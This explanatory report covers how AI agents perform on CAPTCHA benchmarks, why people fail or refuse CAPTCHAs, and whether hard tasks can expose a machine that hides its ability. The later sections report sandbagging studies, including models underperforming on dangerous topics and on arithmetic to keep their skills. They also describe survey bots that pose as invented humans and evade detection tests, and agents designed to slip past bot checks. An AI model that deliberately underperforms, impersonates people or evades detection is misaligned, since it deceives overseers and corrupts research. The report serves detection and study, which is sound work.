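| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% (32.6%) | 5.0% (29.6%) |

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 97.8 to 62 per cent on harder versions of the same puzzles. It scored 90 per cent across all puzzle families, but only some families had harder versions, and those were among its best.

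The trace rule lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score far more, by about 64 points, and moved it from first place to third. For slider puzzles, the trace had to show a real drag over a sufficient distance, with no sudden jumps. For puzzles about clicking targets in order, the simulator rejected clicks that all landed at nearly the same offset from the centres of their targets. Other rules caught illegal moves and agents that repeatedly made the same wrong selection. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98 to 10 per cent on sliders and from 96.5 per cent to zero on restoring scrambled pictures, but its score barely changed on a five-in-a-row board game.

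The figures for single families are rough. GPT-5.4's score for restoring pictures rose from 36.5 to 50.3 per cent under the trace rule, although an extra condition can't raise the score for the same attempts. The two settings must have used different attempts, and chance affected both scores. But chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 88.0 to 23.8 per cent over eight families.

HLL can't establish that the trace rule separates people from agents, because Song and colleagues report no scores for people. The rule against repeated errors would also reject a confused person who chose the same wrong pictures several times. The simulator doesn't reproduce the full bot detection that real websites use.

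### Seeing the target and missing it

A small Swiss study from August 2026 helps explain how a model can solve a puzzle in words and still fail it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* that two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences tested AI models on puzzles from websites whose visitors often switch off JavaScript, the code that lets a site track mouse movements.

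In one puzzle, the visitor has to click the only ring with a gap among many coloured rings. The models mostly failed, but they described the target correctly when the researchers had them explain their answers. One model, for example, described a cyan ring in the lower central part of the picture but gave coordinates that missed it.

Another puzzle was a grid of nine pictures, some of which showed insects. The model Grok found the insects but misnumbered their squares, once choosing a square 10 that didn't exist. Turning on its reasoning mode took Grok from almost useless to nearly perfect on the same pictures. Testing it only with reasoning off would have suggested that insect grids keep AI models out.

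In the third puzzle, the visitor rotates the middle of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven of ten and took 67 seconds. GPT-4o and Grok solved one each, about what guessing would achieve with eight possible positions. A short script by the researchers, which used decades-old methods and no language model, solved all ten in 0.006 seconds each.

The researchers also let the models call the script. GPT-4o and Grok used its answers and scored ten out of ten. Gemini rejected some of them and scored eight. For example, one picture lined up best at about 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45. The script correctly proposed 135 degrees, but Gemini rejected that because the picture still looked slightly crooked.

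Ten rotation puzzles are too few for the exact scores to mean much. The comparison with the script is still informative, because one working program is enough to show that a machine can do a task. These puzzles were easy for machines, even though the three AI models were poorly suited to them.

### The September 2026 results

CaptchaArena offers the best comparison between people and models so far, because both worked on the same puzzles through the same page. Zhang and colleagues made 200 new test puzzles for each of the 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld. The human score comes from only two people, who split the puzzles between them and didn't know the formats beforehand. Three commercial models saw screenshots and had to choose the exact points to click, with one attempt per puzzle. The researchers also trained a small model, CaptchaAgent, on other puzzles of the same types.

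| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | CaptchaAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a button until a bar fills | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose a named object from six pictures | 98.0% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Choose all photographs of, say, crosswalks | 65.5% | 64.0% | 62.5% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| Swap two tiles to complete a line | 100% | 20.0% | 93.5% | 48.0% | 56.3% |
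| Click the far end of a path | 100% | 88.5% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 20.1% |
| Slide a piece into its gap | 99.5% | 13.5% | 40.0% | 16.5% | 43.9% |
| Select every square an object occupies | 73.5% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| Add up the dots on several dice | 83.0% | 9.0% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| All 20 types | 94.1% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 55.6% | 71.7% |

A site that used the button puzzle would learn nothing from a pass about whether the visitor was human. The crosswalk puzzle, which uses a public set of reCAPTCHA v2 images, is hardly better, because GPT-5.4 passed it almost as often as the two people did. The people were, however, about six times as likely as the best model to select exactly the squares that an object occupies. That task would be of some use to a site, but a quarter of human attempts would fail.

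In CaptchaArena, at least one of the three commercial models passed more than 80 per cent of the puzzles in six of the nine types that had defeated every agent in 2025, including the one about clicking anywhere except on the character. The other three types were the slider, the dice and a puzzle about clicking the largest region of a picture. The comparison can't give a precise rate of progress, because the puzzles and the method of control had both changed since 2025, and the earlier test's single attempt per type was weak evidence. Even so, most of the 2025 list of failures was out of date within a year and a half.

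The commercial models in CaptchaArena weren't the strongest available either. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI developer Sharif Shameem announced that the model had finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's browser game built around CAPTCHAs. The levels include reading distorted text, drawing a circle, keeping to a rhythm and parking a car, according to Sim Jae-hoon's 2026 article for the South Korean news agency Yonhap, *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과*.

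The demonstration shows that one agent could, at least eventually, complete a long series of very different tasks that involve drawing, timing and steering as well as recognising pictures. As Sim points out, the game doesn't protect any real website, so finishing it isn't the same as defeating deployed CAPTCHAs. Finishing the game also gives no pass rate, because it doesn't show how many tries each level took, and a real site may block a visitor after a few wrong answers.

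### Why the scores differ so much

An agent's success depends heavily on which model it uses. In HLL, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 96.5 per cent of the scrambled pictures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none. The ranking of models also changes with the task. GPT-5.4 did worst overall of the three commercial models in CaptchaArena, but beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by 25 points on clicking the end of a path. GPT-5.4 passed only 20 per cent of the tile-swapping puzzles, although Liu and colleagues had found that leading models passed 80 to 90 per cent of puzzles of this type.

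The software that connects a model to a browser can hold a good model back. One such program, Browser Use, often works with a numbered list of buttons and other page elements instead of points on the screen, which suits most web pages but not a puzzle that requires a click at one exact spot. Zhang and colleagues cite MirrorCAPTCHA, a 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 puzzles of 18 types, in which every agent that ran through Browser Use scored zero on six types. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to software that can't handle fine interaction, which is plausible because every model scored zero on the same types.

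CaptchaArena has clearer cases. The agent UI-TARS scored zero on the button puzzle because its commands don't include holding a button down. It also scored zero on 12 types of puzzle from the Halligan collection, but it got past the start screen to the puzzle in only 11 of 1,200 attempts, so those scores are almost no evidence of whether the model could solve them.

Scores also depend on when an attempt is cut off. HLL allowed 20 minutes, which few websites would, so its scores for clean pages may overstate how well agents would do on a site with a tight limit. CaptchaArena stopped each attempt after 15 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an answer to only 86.3 per cent of the puzzles, and about 80 per cent of those answers were correct. When the task was to click the end of a path, 93 per cent of its submitted answers were correct, but its official score was 63.0 per cent. It therefore failed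 some puzzles because it did not finish them, which a higher limit or better software might fix.

The way a benchmark marks clicks can affect an agent's score as much as the agent's ability does. Some benchmarks accept any click inside a rectangle drawn around the target. In the puzzle about the largest region of a picture, the region has an irregular outline, so the rectangle includes a good deal of background. Zhang and colleagues marked the same UI-TARS clicks both ways. UI-TARS passed 33.0 per cent of the time when the click had to fall inside the region itself and 77.5 per cent under the rectangle rule. A reader who compares two studies without checking how they marked clicks could mistake such a difference for a great improvement in AI.

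As for the puzzles, models now do well at recognising what is in a picture and much worse at locating it precisely, counting, or getting many small judgments right at once. The last of these produces large gaps between people and models out of fairly small differences in skill. Take a photograph cut into sixteen squares, and suppose for simplicity that a solver's mistakes on different squares are independent. A solver who judges each square correctly with probability p passes the whole puzzle with probability

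p¹⁶

A solver that gets 88 per cent of single squares right will pass 12.5 per cent of the time, like the best model, while one that gets 98 per cent right will pass 73.5 per cent of the time, like people. Requiring every square to be right therefore turns a gap of 10 points per square into one of 61 points per puzzle, which helps sites today. But the gap could close quickly, because a model that improved from 88 to 98 per cent on single squares would match people on whole puzzles.

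### What a failure leaves open

When an agent fails a puzzle, only that combination of model, software and settings has failed, and someone trying to get past a website's CAPTCHA can try another. In CaptchaArena, the highest average for any single system was 71.7 per cent, but an operator who used the best system for each type of puzzle would have passed about 80 per cent. That estimate is slightly high because it assumes the operator knows in advance which system is best for each type. Retrying also helps. With five attempts at each puzzle, CaptchaAgent would solve 86.8 per cent of them at least once.

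Training can remove a weakness without a larger model. CaptchaAgent began as Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, which passed 11.4 per cent of the puzzles. Versions with three or four times as many parameters did no better. These models failed mainly because they worked on the page and then stopped without pressing "submit". The small model averaged 56.6 per cent on the four puzzle types that submit automatically, but no more than 0.5 per cent on any of the other sixteen. After training on 12,000 example puzzles, it averaged 70.5 per cent overall, and practice with automatic marking added 1.2 points.

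A failure shared by many different systems is better evidence of what machines currently can't do. None of the thirteen systems tested solved more than 12.5 per cent of the puzzles that involve selecting every square an object occupies, or more than 22.5 per cent of the dice puzzles. But all thirteen were AI models working from screenshots, and the Bern script shows that a program written for a single type of puzzle may solve it easily.

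Designers are also still inventing puzzles that agents fail. The best agent scored only 5.9 per cent on the 27 types from Liu and colleagues. *DualMirage*, a CAPTCHA based on visual illusions, blocked up to 100 per cent of attempts by AI models, depending on the model, while people passed it 95.8 per cent of the time on average. It partly works by adding changes to the picture that people can't see but that mislead a model, sometimes into a response that identifies it as a machine. This worked 58.8 per cent of the time when the designers could inspect the model they were targeting, and 21.9 per cent of the time when they couldn't. The lower figure is more relevant because a website usually can't inspect the models that visit it.

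New puzzles do delay AI agents, because what a model learns from one set of puzzles only partly carries over to another. CaptchaAgent passed 71.7 per cent of puzzles like those in its training, 51.0 per cent of Luo and colleagues' versions of the same types, and 20.0 per cent of the 2,600 challenges in the Halligan collection, whose types were new to it. It passed 2 per cent of the challenges in that collection that imitate reCAPTCHA v2. But the Halligan system, which was not trained on any of the 2,600 challenges, had already solved 60.7 per cent of them in 2025.

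## Why do people fail or refuse these tests?

People fail some CAPTCHAs very often, and some people give up or never try, so a failed CAPTCHA is not strong evidence of a machine.

A well-known set of measurements is now mainly of historical interest. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) paid 1,400 people to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the main types then used on popular websites. They took their figures for bots from papers that other researchers published between 2014 and 2021.

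| CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 85% |
| Pictures from hCaptcha, a rival service | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 98% |
| Slider puzzle | 28–30 s | not available | 96% |
| Rotating or choosing pictures in a game | 18–42 s | not available | not available |

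Searles and colleagues concluded that bots can beat people on both speed and accuracy. That was probably right, but the people and the bots weren't tested on the same puzzles. The human figure for the checkbox is the share of people whom Google let through without showing them pictures, so it doesn't measure skill. For distorted text, the researchers showed each picture to three people and counted how often at least two of them typed the same thing. Agreement averaged 65 per cent but rose to 85 per cent when they ignored capitalisation, so many of the apparent errors were only differences between capital and small letters.

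People do much worse in newer tests of audio puzzles. Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Being Wrong Is Right*, gave 50 native English speakers one puzzle from each of nine earlier audio designs. Success ranged from 96 per cent on the easiest design to 6 per cent on the hardest. In two of the designs, listeners typed a string of spoken letters and digits. They passed 18 per cent of the time on the ordinary version and 94 per cent of the time when there was a two-second pause between characters.

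The best AI attack passed at least 45 per cent of the time on each of the nine designs, while people fell below that rate on five. On the hardest design, people were therefore at least 1.7 times as likely to fail as the best attacker. Bao and colleagues rebuilt the older designs and were presenting rivals to them, so the originals may be somewhat easier. But the audio puzzles that websites use are also hard. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 63 people, some with visual impairments. On a strict count, people succeeded at the first attempt 61.9 per cent of the time on average. Solvers that combined speech recognition with a language model succeeded about 50 per cent of the time.

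### Giving up

Accuracy figures usually leave out people who quit. Searles and colleagues noticed that their participants had solved more CAPTCHAs than those who finished the study could have solved alone, so they ran a second study to count the dropouts. Of the 574 people who started, 174 (30 per cent) left before the end. The rate varied from 18 to 45 per cent across four groups. People who thought they were testing account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as people who knew they were testing CAPTCHAs.

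Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate among people filling in account forms, but raised it by half among those only solving CAPTCHAs. It's hard to see why better pay would drive people away. The groups were small and took part one after another, so something other than pay may have caused the difference.

These participants faced ten CAPTCHAs in a row for a small payment, and online workers abandon other tasks too. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that 355 of 681 workers (52 per cent) quit a task in which they judged a series of statements. The 30 per cent is therefore not a measure of how many web users leave a site when they see a CAPTCHA.

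### Perception and disability

Some people cannot see or hear the puzzle. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), describes the obstacles. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads web pages aloud. It can't read letters inside a picture, and the site can't supply a written description because a bot could read it too.

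The usual alternative to a visual CAPTCHA is an audio one, which deaf people can't use, so people who are both deaf and blind have no option. Audio is also awkward for blind people who hear well. They may have to follow distorted speech while their screen reader is talking, and they can't dwell on a sound the way a viewer can on a picture. Asking to hear it again often brings up a new puzzle. Even someone who hears a number clearly may not know whether to type "7" or "seven".

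Distorted letters are hard for people with dyslexia, and sums are hard for people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers. W3C adds that a test that routinely takes several attempts is a poor choice for anyone with an anxiety disorder. Older people are also at a disadvantage, at least on tests with a time limit. In the 2023 study, solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, which would make a 70-year-old about 4.5 seconds slower than a 20-year-old.

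*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) tested reCAPTCHA on a small sample of users. Ordinary users got 82.5 per cent of attempts right. People with visual impairments got 70.6 per cent right with their glasses on and 48.4 per cent without them, which made them about three times as likely as ordinary users to fail an attempt without glasses. The New Zealand Government's web guidance recommends avoiding CAPTCHAs where possible because of such barriers.

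### Language, culture and attention

Many CAPTCHAs assume that the visitor reads English. W3C points out that people who don't may be unable to recognise a distorted letter, or may not have it on their keyboard. CAPTCHAs in any other script have the same problem. In *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026), people solved the best version 90.3 per cent of the time, but most of the world's web users don't read Bengali.

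Puzzles can also depend on knowledge that their designers take for granted. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025) describes a test meant to separate people from machines by hiding a picture inside a visual illusion. Twenty of 23 people passed at the first attempt. People failed mainly because they didn't know the name of the character in the picture, even though they saw it and recognised it from television.

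People who can do a task can still make mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' dice puzzles, for example, a single miscounted die was enough to fail. Carelessness doesn't explain every failure, though. All 50 listeners in Bao and colleagues' study passed three attention checks, yet nearly all failed the hardest audio puzzle.

### Privacy settings

A visitor can look suspicious before answering anything. According to W3C, private browsing or blocked cookies can make Google's checkbox fall back on a traditional puzzle. Some people who then ask for the audio version get only a message that their computer or network "may be sending automated queries". A blind person who browses privately or blocks cookies can therefore be left without a version she can solve.

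Background scoring also treats groups of real people differently. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added Google's checkbox to the pages where people at the University of California, Irvine created accounts and reset passwords. More than 3,600 people used it over 13 months. They had to log in to the university's network first, so the researchers could be confident that they were human. Google's software still gave them a picture puzzle in 20 per cent of sessions. Judging by solving times, first-year students got pictures in 38 per cent of their sessions and final-year students in 13 per cent. The study doesn't establish why the rates differed.

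Different checks also flag different people, so the choice of check affects who is excluded from a survey. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), about 1,800 Americans took a survey with two bot checks running in the background. Google's check gave 15 of them scores typical of bots. The other, run by the recruitment company Prolific, identified no bots, although it couldn't evaluate 2.8 per cent of the participants. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a survey that included an instruction in white text, which people couldn't see but a program could read. Sixteen participants gave the answer it specified, and Google's check gave only two of them low scores.

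### Reasons to refuse

People who could pass a test may decide not to take it. The simplest reason is time. W3C cites a Cloudflare estimate that a CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds on average, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wanted to leave a comment. CAPTCHAs are also irritating. When Searles and colleagues surveyed 108 users of the university service, 40 per cent called the picture puzzles annoying, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for the checkbox.

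Other people distrust the request. Some sites demand a phone number as proof, and W3C notes that web users are increasingly reluctant to give one because they expect sales calls. In a chat, a sudden demand to do a sum or type an odd phrase may look like the start of a scam. It can also be insulting, particularly to someone who has just confided something personal. The respondent may then leave or reply with a joke, which an already suspicious tester will probably count as evasion.

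### An expert mistaken for a computer

A person can also arouse suspicion by doing too well. In November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston held a contest modelled on Turing's imitation game, for a prize founded by Hugh Loebner. Shieber (1994), who was a referee, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Ten judges, chosen from the public for having no special knowledge of computing, held typed conversations with six programs and two people, each on a fixed topic and lasting about seven minutes. The judges ranked the eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the computers ended and the people began.

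One of the people was Cynthia Clay, a writer who, according to the website Gigamonkeys, was among forty people who had answered an advertisement. Her topic was Shakespeare. Three judges put her among the computers, and at least one did so on the grounds that no "human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". (Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two judges who took a person for a computer, where Shieber counts three.)

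That judge needed to compare how likely a person in Clay's position was to know so much with how likely a program was, and misjudged both. The human contestants chose their own topics, and someone who chooses Shakespeare is likely to know a lot about him, even though most people know little. The programs of 1991 had little knowledge of anything, and many of them repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns changed. Five judges took the winning program for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense could seem intentional.

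As a group, the judges did better than this suggests, since their average rankings put both people above all six programs. The errors came from individual judges who had a fixed idea of how much a person could know. A judge today would have more reason to be suspicious, because an AI model can discuss Shakespeare at length, but could still mistake a human expert for a program.

Bao and colleagues built a similar expectation into their two CAPTCHAs, which play sounds that most people mishear and accept only the common mistake as correct. AI models passed one at most 19 per cent of the time and the other at most 17 per cent. But 22 per cent of people failed one and 10 per cent failed the other, and anyone who hears the sounds accurately will fail.

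### People treated as AI

Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a Bloomberg report on call-centre workers in Australia, Canada, Greece and the US whose callers keep asking them to prove that they aren't machines. Seth, an American worker, gets the question about once a week. One caller quizzed him about his hobbies for some 20 minutes, including what kind of fishing rod he used, as if "to see if I glitched".

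Customer support workers have invented their own ways to prove they are human. Sarah, who works on benefits fraud, has noticed that AI systems let callers talk without cutting them off, so she interrupts people who shout. Lindsey, who handles credit cards, coughs or giggles, and even asks callers what she could say to convince them, according to NextDraft's *Human Resources*. A machine could play a recorded cough, so none of this can convince a determined caller. In Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, a worker complains that some callers yell and hang up. Those callers go without help, and the worker takes abuse over an accusation she couldn't disprove. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

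Survey respondents may never learn that they were suspected of using AI. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compares an automatic detector with manual review. In a survey of professionals, the detector flagged ten responses that the reviewers considered legitimate, and rated nine of them 100 per cent AI-generated. The reviewers may have been wrong about some, but a researcher who deleted every response the detector flagged would probably have discarded honest answers. The harm is more direct on websites, where somebody who can't get past a CAPTCHA may be unable to open an account or buy anything.

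### Unable or unwilling?

A tester usually can't tell whether a visitor was unable or unwilling to complete a test. If the visitor closes the page, the website records only that no answer arrived, not whether the visitor was blind, busy, offended or a program that had reached its step limit.

*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell why people fail or refuse, even when researchers check responses by hand. The study surveyed people who communicate through devices that speak for them, and its paid online survey attracted many false responses. The researchers excluded anyone who selected an organisation that didn't exist, which they took as a sign of either inattention or unfamiliarity with the community. After earlier screening had removed 610 responses, they dropped another 29 because the respondents had sent obviously false documents or hadn't replied, which left 53.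 Sending a photograph of a famous device user is good evidence of fraud, but silence is much weaker evidence, because a genuine user might have missed the message or found it tiring to answer. W3C notes that disabled people are generally reluctant to disclose their disability online, so some may have objected to providing proof.

Offering a different kind of task helps a little in finding out why someone failed. Someone who fails a picture puzzle but passes an audio one probably had trouble with the pictures. W3C recommends this for logic puzzles, so that a person who can't solve one can ask for another type. If someone refuses every alternative, the tester still doesn't know why, and asking won't settle it because a machine can give any reason a person can.

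Refusal is stronger evidence that a visitor is a machine when the test is easy and passing brings a reward. At the university in California, people needed the accounts for their courses, and the researchers had chosen Google's easy setting. People failed 7 per cent of picture puzzles but could try again, and only 19 of 9,538 sessions (0.2 per cent) failed altogether. In the 2025 survey with the hidden text, 0.2 per cent of participants failed to get past the checkboxes. Puzzles that are easy for people can still be hard for machines. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) reports that 99.5 per cent of 182 people could read a number that stood out from its background only by its movement, while none of the AI models tested could.

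If only 0.2 per cent of people fail to get through, an agent that fails one time in ten is 50 times as likely to fail as a person. But this holds only if the 0.2 per cent includes everyone who gave up. At the university, 369 sessions produced no complete form, probably because of refreshed pages and other errors. If all of those were people who gave up, about 4 per cent of people failed, and the agent is only about 2.5 times as likely to fail. The users were also mostly young and at ease with computers. At a site with a broader public, more people would fail, including many who couldn't see or hear the puzzle.

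A stranger in a chat gains much less from passing. Unless she wants something from the person testing her, she loses nothing by ignoring the question, and many honest people would ignore it.

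## Can a hard task expose a machine that hides its ability?

One of Turing's sample questions for his interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness takes about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The right answer is 105721, so whoever did the sum forgot to carry a one into the hundreds, as people often do. Turing doesn't mention the error. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, saying "I never could write poetry".

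Later in the paper, Turing deals with the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. If that were so, an interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it sums, because it would be too accurate. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He thought a fault in such a machine would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake. For example, it might give an answer of minus seven instead of making a human mistake like forgetting a carry.

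Turing wrote that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would at once give away a man who tried to pass for a machine. He raised this because it seemed to make the game unfair to machines, which might think well but differently from people. It also matters to anyone who sets challenge tasks, because a machine can deliberately perform below its ability, while an unaided person can't exceed human limits.

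A hard arithmetic problem exposes a machine that tries to get it right or hides its ability badly, but not one that fails the way a person would.

### Failing at the right rate

Suppose a machine can get a sum right with probability a, and an unaided person manages it in the time allowed with a smaller probability p. The machine can match the person by trying on a random share of the sums equal to

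p / a

and giving wrong answers to the rest. If people succeed 1 per cent of the time and the machine can succeed 99 per cent of the time, it should try about one sum in 99. A tester who only counts right answers will then get the same results from both, and neither outcome is evidence of anything. A person who wanted to match the machine would have to try on 99 times as many sums as there are.

To hide its ability, a machine needs a fair idea of what people can do. This is easy to judge for a column of fifty figures but harder for the capital of South Dakota, which some people know and others don't. The machine can also give itself away by getting too many answers wrong. If a test has 20 questions with two options each, on a subject no unaided person could know, someone who guesses will get about ten right. The chance of getting all 20 wrong by guessing is about one in a million, so a respondent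 who does so almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. But a machine can avoid this mistake by answering at random, without knowing anything about people.

### Saying nothing

A machine can hide an ability completely, and without any skill, by staying silent. In *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, Warwick and Shah (2016) asked whether a machine could pass Turing's test this way.

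Warwick and Shah ran contests in which a judge typed to two hidden respondents at once, a person and a machine, for five minutes. The judge then marked each one as human, machine or unsure. At the Royal Society in London in June 2014, a program called Cleverbot sent only blank lines in reply to six messages. The judge knew that one of the two respondents was a machine and correctly identified the human, but still marked Cleverbot as unsure. At the University of Reading in 2008, four of the 12 judges who met a program called Brother Jerome were unsure about it. Warwick and Shah reproduce three of those conversations, which consist largely of blank replies. Technical faults caused the silences, so they were not a strategy.

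Warwick and Shah treat Turing's prediction that judges would make the right identification at most 70 per cent of the time as a pass mark. They reason that a machine passes if at least 30 per cent of its judges are unsure, because "unsure" is not a right identification. Brother Jerome passed by that count, although they say it would be churlish to claim so. They point out that one could even remove the computer and still get a pass. They consider this loophole a serious flaw in the test, since nobody wants to conclude that stones and rocks think.

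Turing's own rules close most of this loophole. A player who receives a question "must answer", and the interrogator must end by saying which player is which. Much of the loophole comes from the third box on the score sheet, which lets the judge be unsure. Without it, Cleverbot's judge, who had already recognised the person, would presumably have named Cleverbot as the machine. In an interview about her co-written book, *Turing's Imitation Game*, Shah (2016) herself describes Turing's standard as answering any question "in a satisfactory and sustained manner". A machine that left the screen blank could hardly meet that standard, although Turing used those adjectives about a machine defending its own sonnet, not as a rule of the game.

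Warwick and Shah consider one fix, voiding any conversation in which a respondent says nothing for 15 or 20 seconds. They object that the rule would also have to apply to people, who would then behave more mechanically and be easier to imitate. A machine could also get round it by typing some letters and deleting them. Their further objection, that it is unscientific to throw out results one doesn't like, is weaker, because a rule that the organisers set before the contest would apply whatever the results.

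None of this helps someone chatting with a single respondent. If people and machines are equally likely to fall silent, "unsure" is the right verdict on a respondent who does. The person chatting can refuse to continue until she gets an answer, just as a website can refuse to open an account. This protects her but doesn't tell her whether the respondent was a person or a machine.

### Models that hide what they can do

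By 2024, language models could deliberately underperform when asked, as Turing had imagined. Researchers call this sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. In the same year, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that some models got more multiplication problems wrong after reading that a high score would make them lose their skill at arithmetic, even though nobody had told them to fail.

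Online surveys provide the closest evidence for challenge tasks, because survey researchers pay for human answers and others have a motive to fake them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in surveys as an invented person. For each run, the program receives details such as age, education, income and home state, and it keeps its earlier answers in memory. Westwood used a single prompt of about 500 words to instruct the model to answer in character and imitate realistic human limitations. The main experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini, and Westwood repeated each question with 300 invented people.

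He first tried 20 attention checks, the simple questions that survey researchers use to catch careless people and crude bots. These are easy for humans, and the program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials. Another question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time, and seven of nine other models did the same.

The next six tasks were what Westwood calls "reverse shibboleths", which are easy for a language model and difficult or impossible for most people. The program declined them in 97.7 per cent of trials.

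| Task | Share of trials in which the program attempted it |
|---|---|
| Solve a calculus problem | 11.7% |
| Answer an anatomy question | 2.0% |
| Translate into Mandarin | 0.3% |
| Quote the US Constitution exactly | 0% |
| Write code in FORTRAN, an old programming language | 0% |
| Give the weather in Chicago in 1978 | 0% |

Most of the few attempts came from invented people with postgraduate degrees. The excuses also varied, so a researcher couldn't identify the program by looking for repeated sentences.

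The 97.7 per cent figure measures what a prepared program can do, because Westwood developed the prompt on two groups of questions, one of which was this kind. He then used it unchanged on everything else, so the attention-check result is a fairer guide to how the program handles something new. He also didn't give the tasks to people. Some people can do calculus and some speak Mandarin, so without knowing how often people attempt such tasks, nobody can calculate how much evidence a refusal provides.

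The state capitals test gives clearer evidence of hiding. Westwood had the program name the capitals of all 50 American states. It got 95.5 per cent right when playing people with postgraduate degrees and 30.0 per cent when playing people who hadn't finished high school. The same model played every character, so it must have been able to answer most of the questions it got wrong or withheld. It correctly named the capital of its character's own state 90.7 per cent of the time, which is realistic. But Westwood considered its overall average of 74.8 per cent unrealistically high for typical Americans, and that might have exposed the program.

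### When the hiding fails

A year later, a different group from CaptchaArena's added the human comparison. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to three commercial agents: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus. The agents' short instructions included a warning not to reveal superhuman abilities. The researchers picked out five tests that flagged more than 40 per cent of these agents' responses and fewer than 2 per cent of people's.

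One of the five was a reverse shibboleth in several parts. So agents gave themselves away on a machine-easy task at least 40 per cent of the time, despite being instructed not to. Westwood's program had attempted such tasks only 2.3 per cent of the time. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if a general instruction to hide works much less well than a prompt tuned on the same kind of question.

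In the study, the best test, based on typing patterns, flagged none of the people. Adding the reverse shibboleth flagged 1.4 per cent of them, so that is the reverse shibboleth's own error rate. If it flagged only just over 40 per cent of the agents, a pass was about 28 times as likely to come from an agent as from a person, and a failure was about 1.6 times as likely to come from a person as from an agent. The real figures may be higher, because the published table combines the tests. Typing patterns alone had already caught every one of these agents, so the table can't show how many the reverse shibboleth would have caught by itself.

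Agents are harder to detect when their designers can prepare for the tests. Zhang and colleagues invited outside experts to build agents that could complete the survey undetected. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests were caught every time. A seventh, whose designer had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey itself, was never caught. Its failures on the hard task were therefore not evidence that a person was answering.

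This secrecy conflicts with the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, which allows only the random numbers used to generate each test to be secret. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend that researchers keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them. This is probably unavoidable for a task that a machine can fail at will, since new random numbers don't make a sum any harder to get wrong on purpose.

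The undetected agent in Zhang and colleagues' study took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. They conclude that nobody could earn money that way, which is right at those prices, though Westwood put the cost of his own program at about five cents a survey. An attacker might also want to change a poll's result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost about $324. The attacker would still need to get that many false accounts into the sample, which is likely to be harder.

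Estimates of how many such agents answer online surveys vary widely. Zhang and colleagues flagged between 6 per cent of respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific and 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4 per cent of the people they tested in person. Some of those flagged online may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not human, though about 16 per cent did at a thirteenth company. Prolific paid for that study and made the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the danger and conflates different risks. Their criticism is mainly about the size of the problem and does not undermine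 the demonstration that a program can hide an ability.

### People who pose as agents

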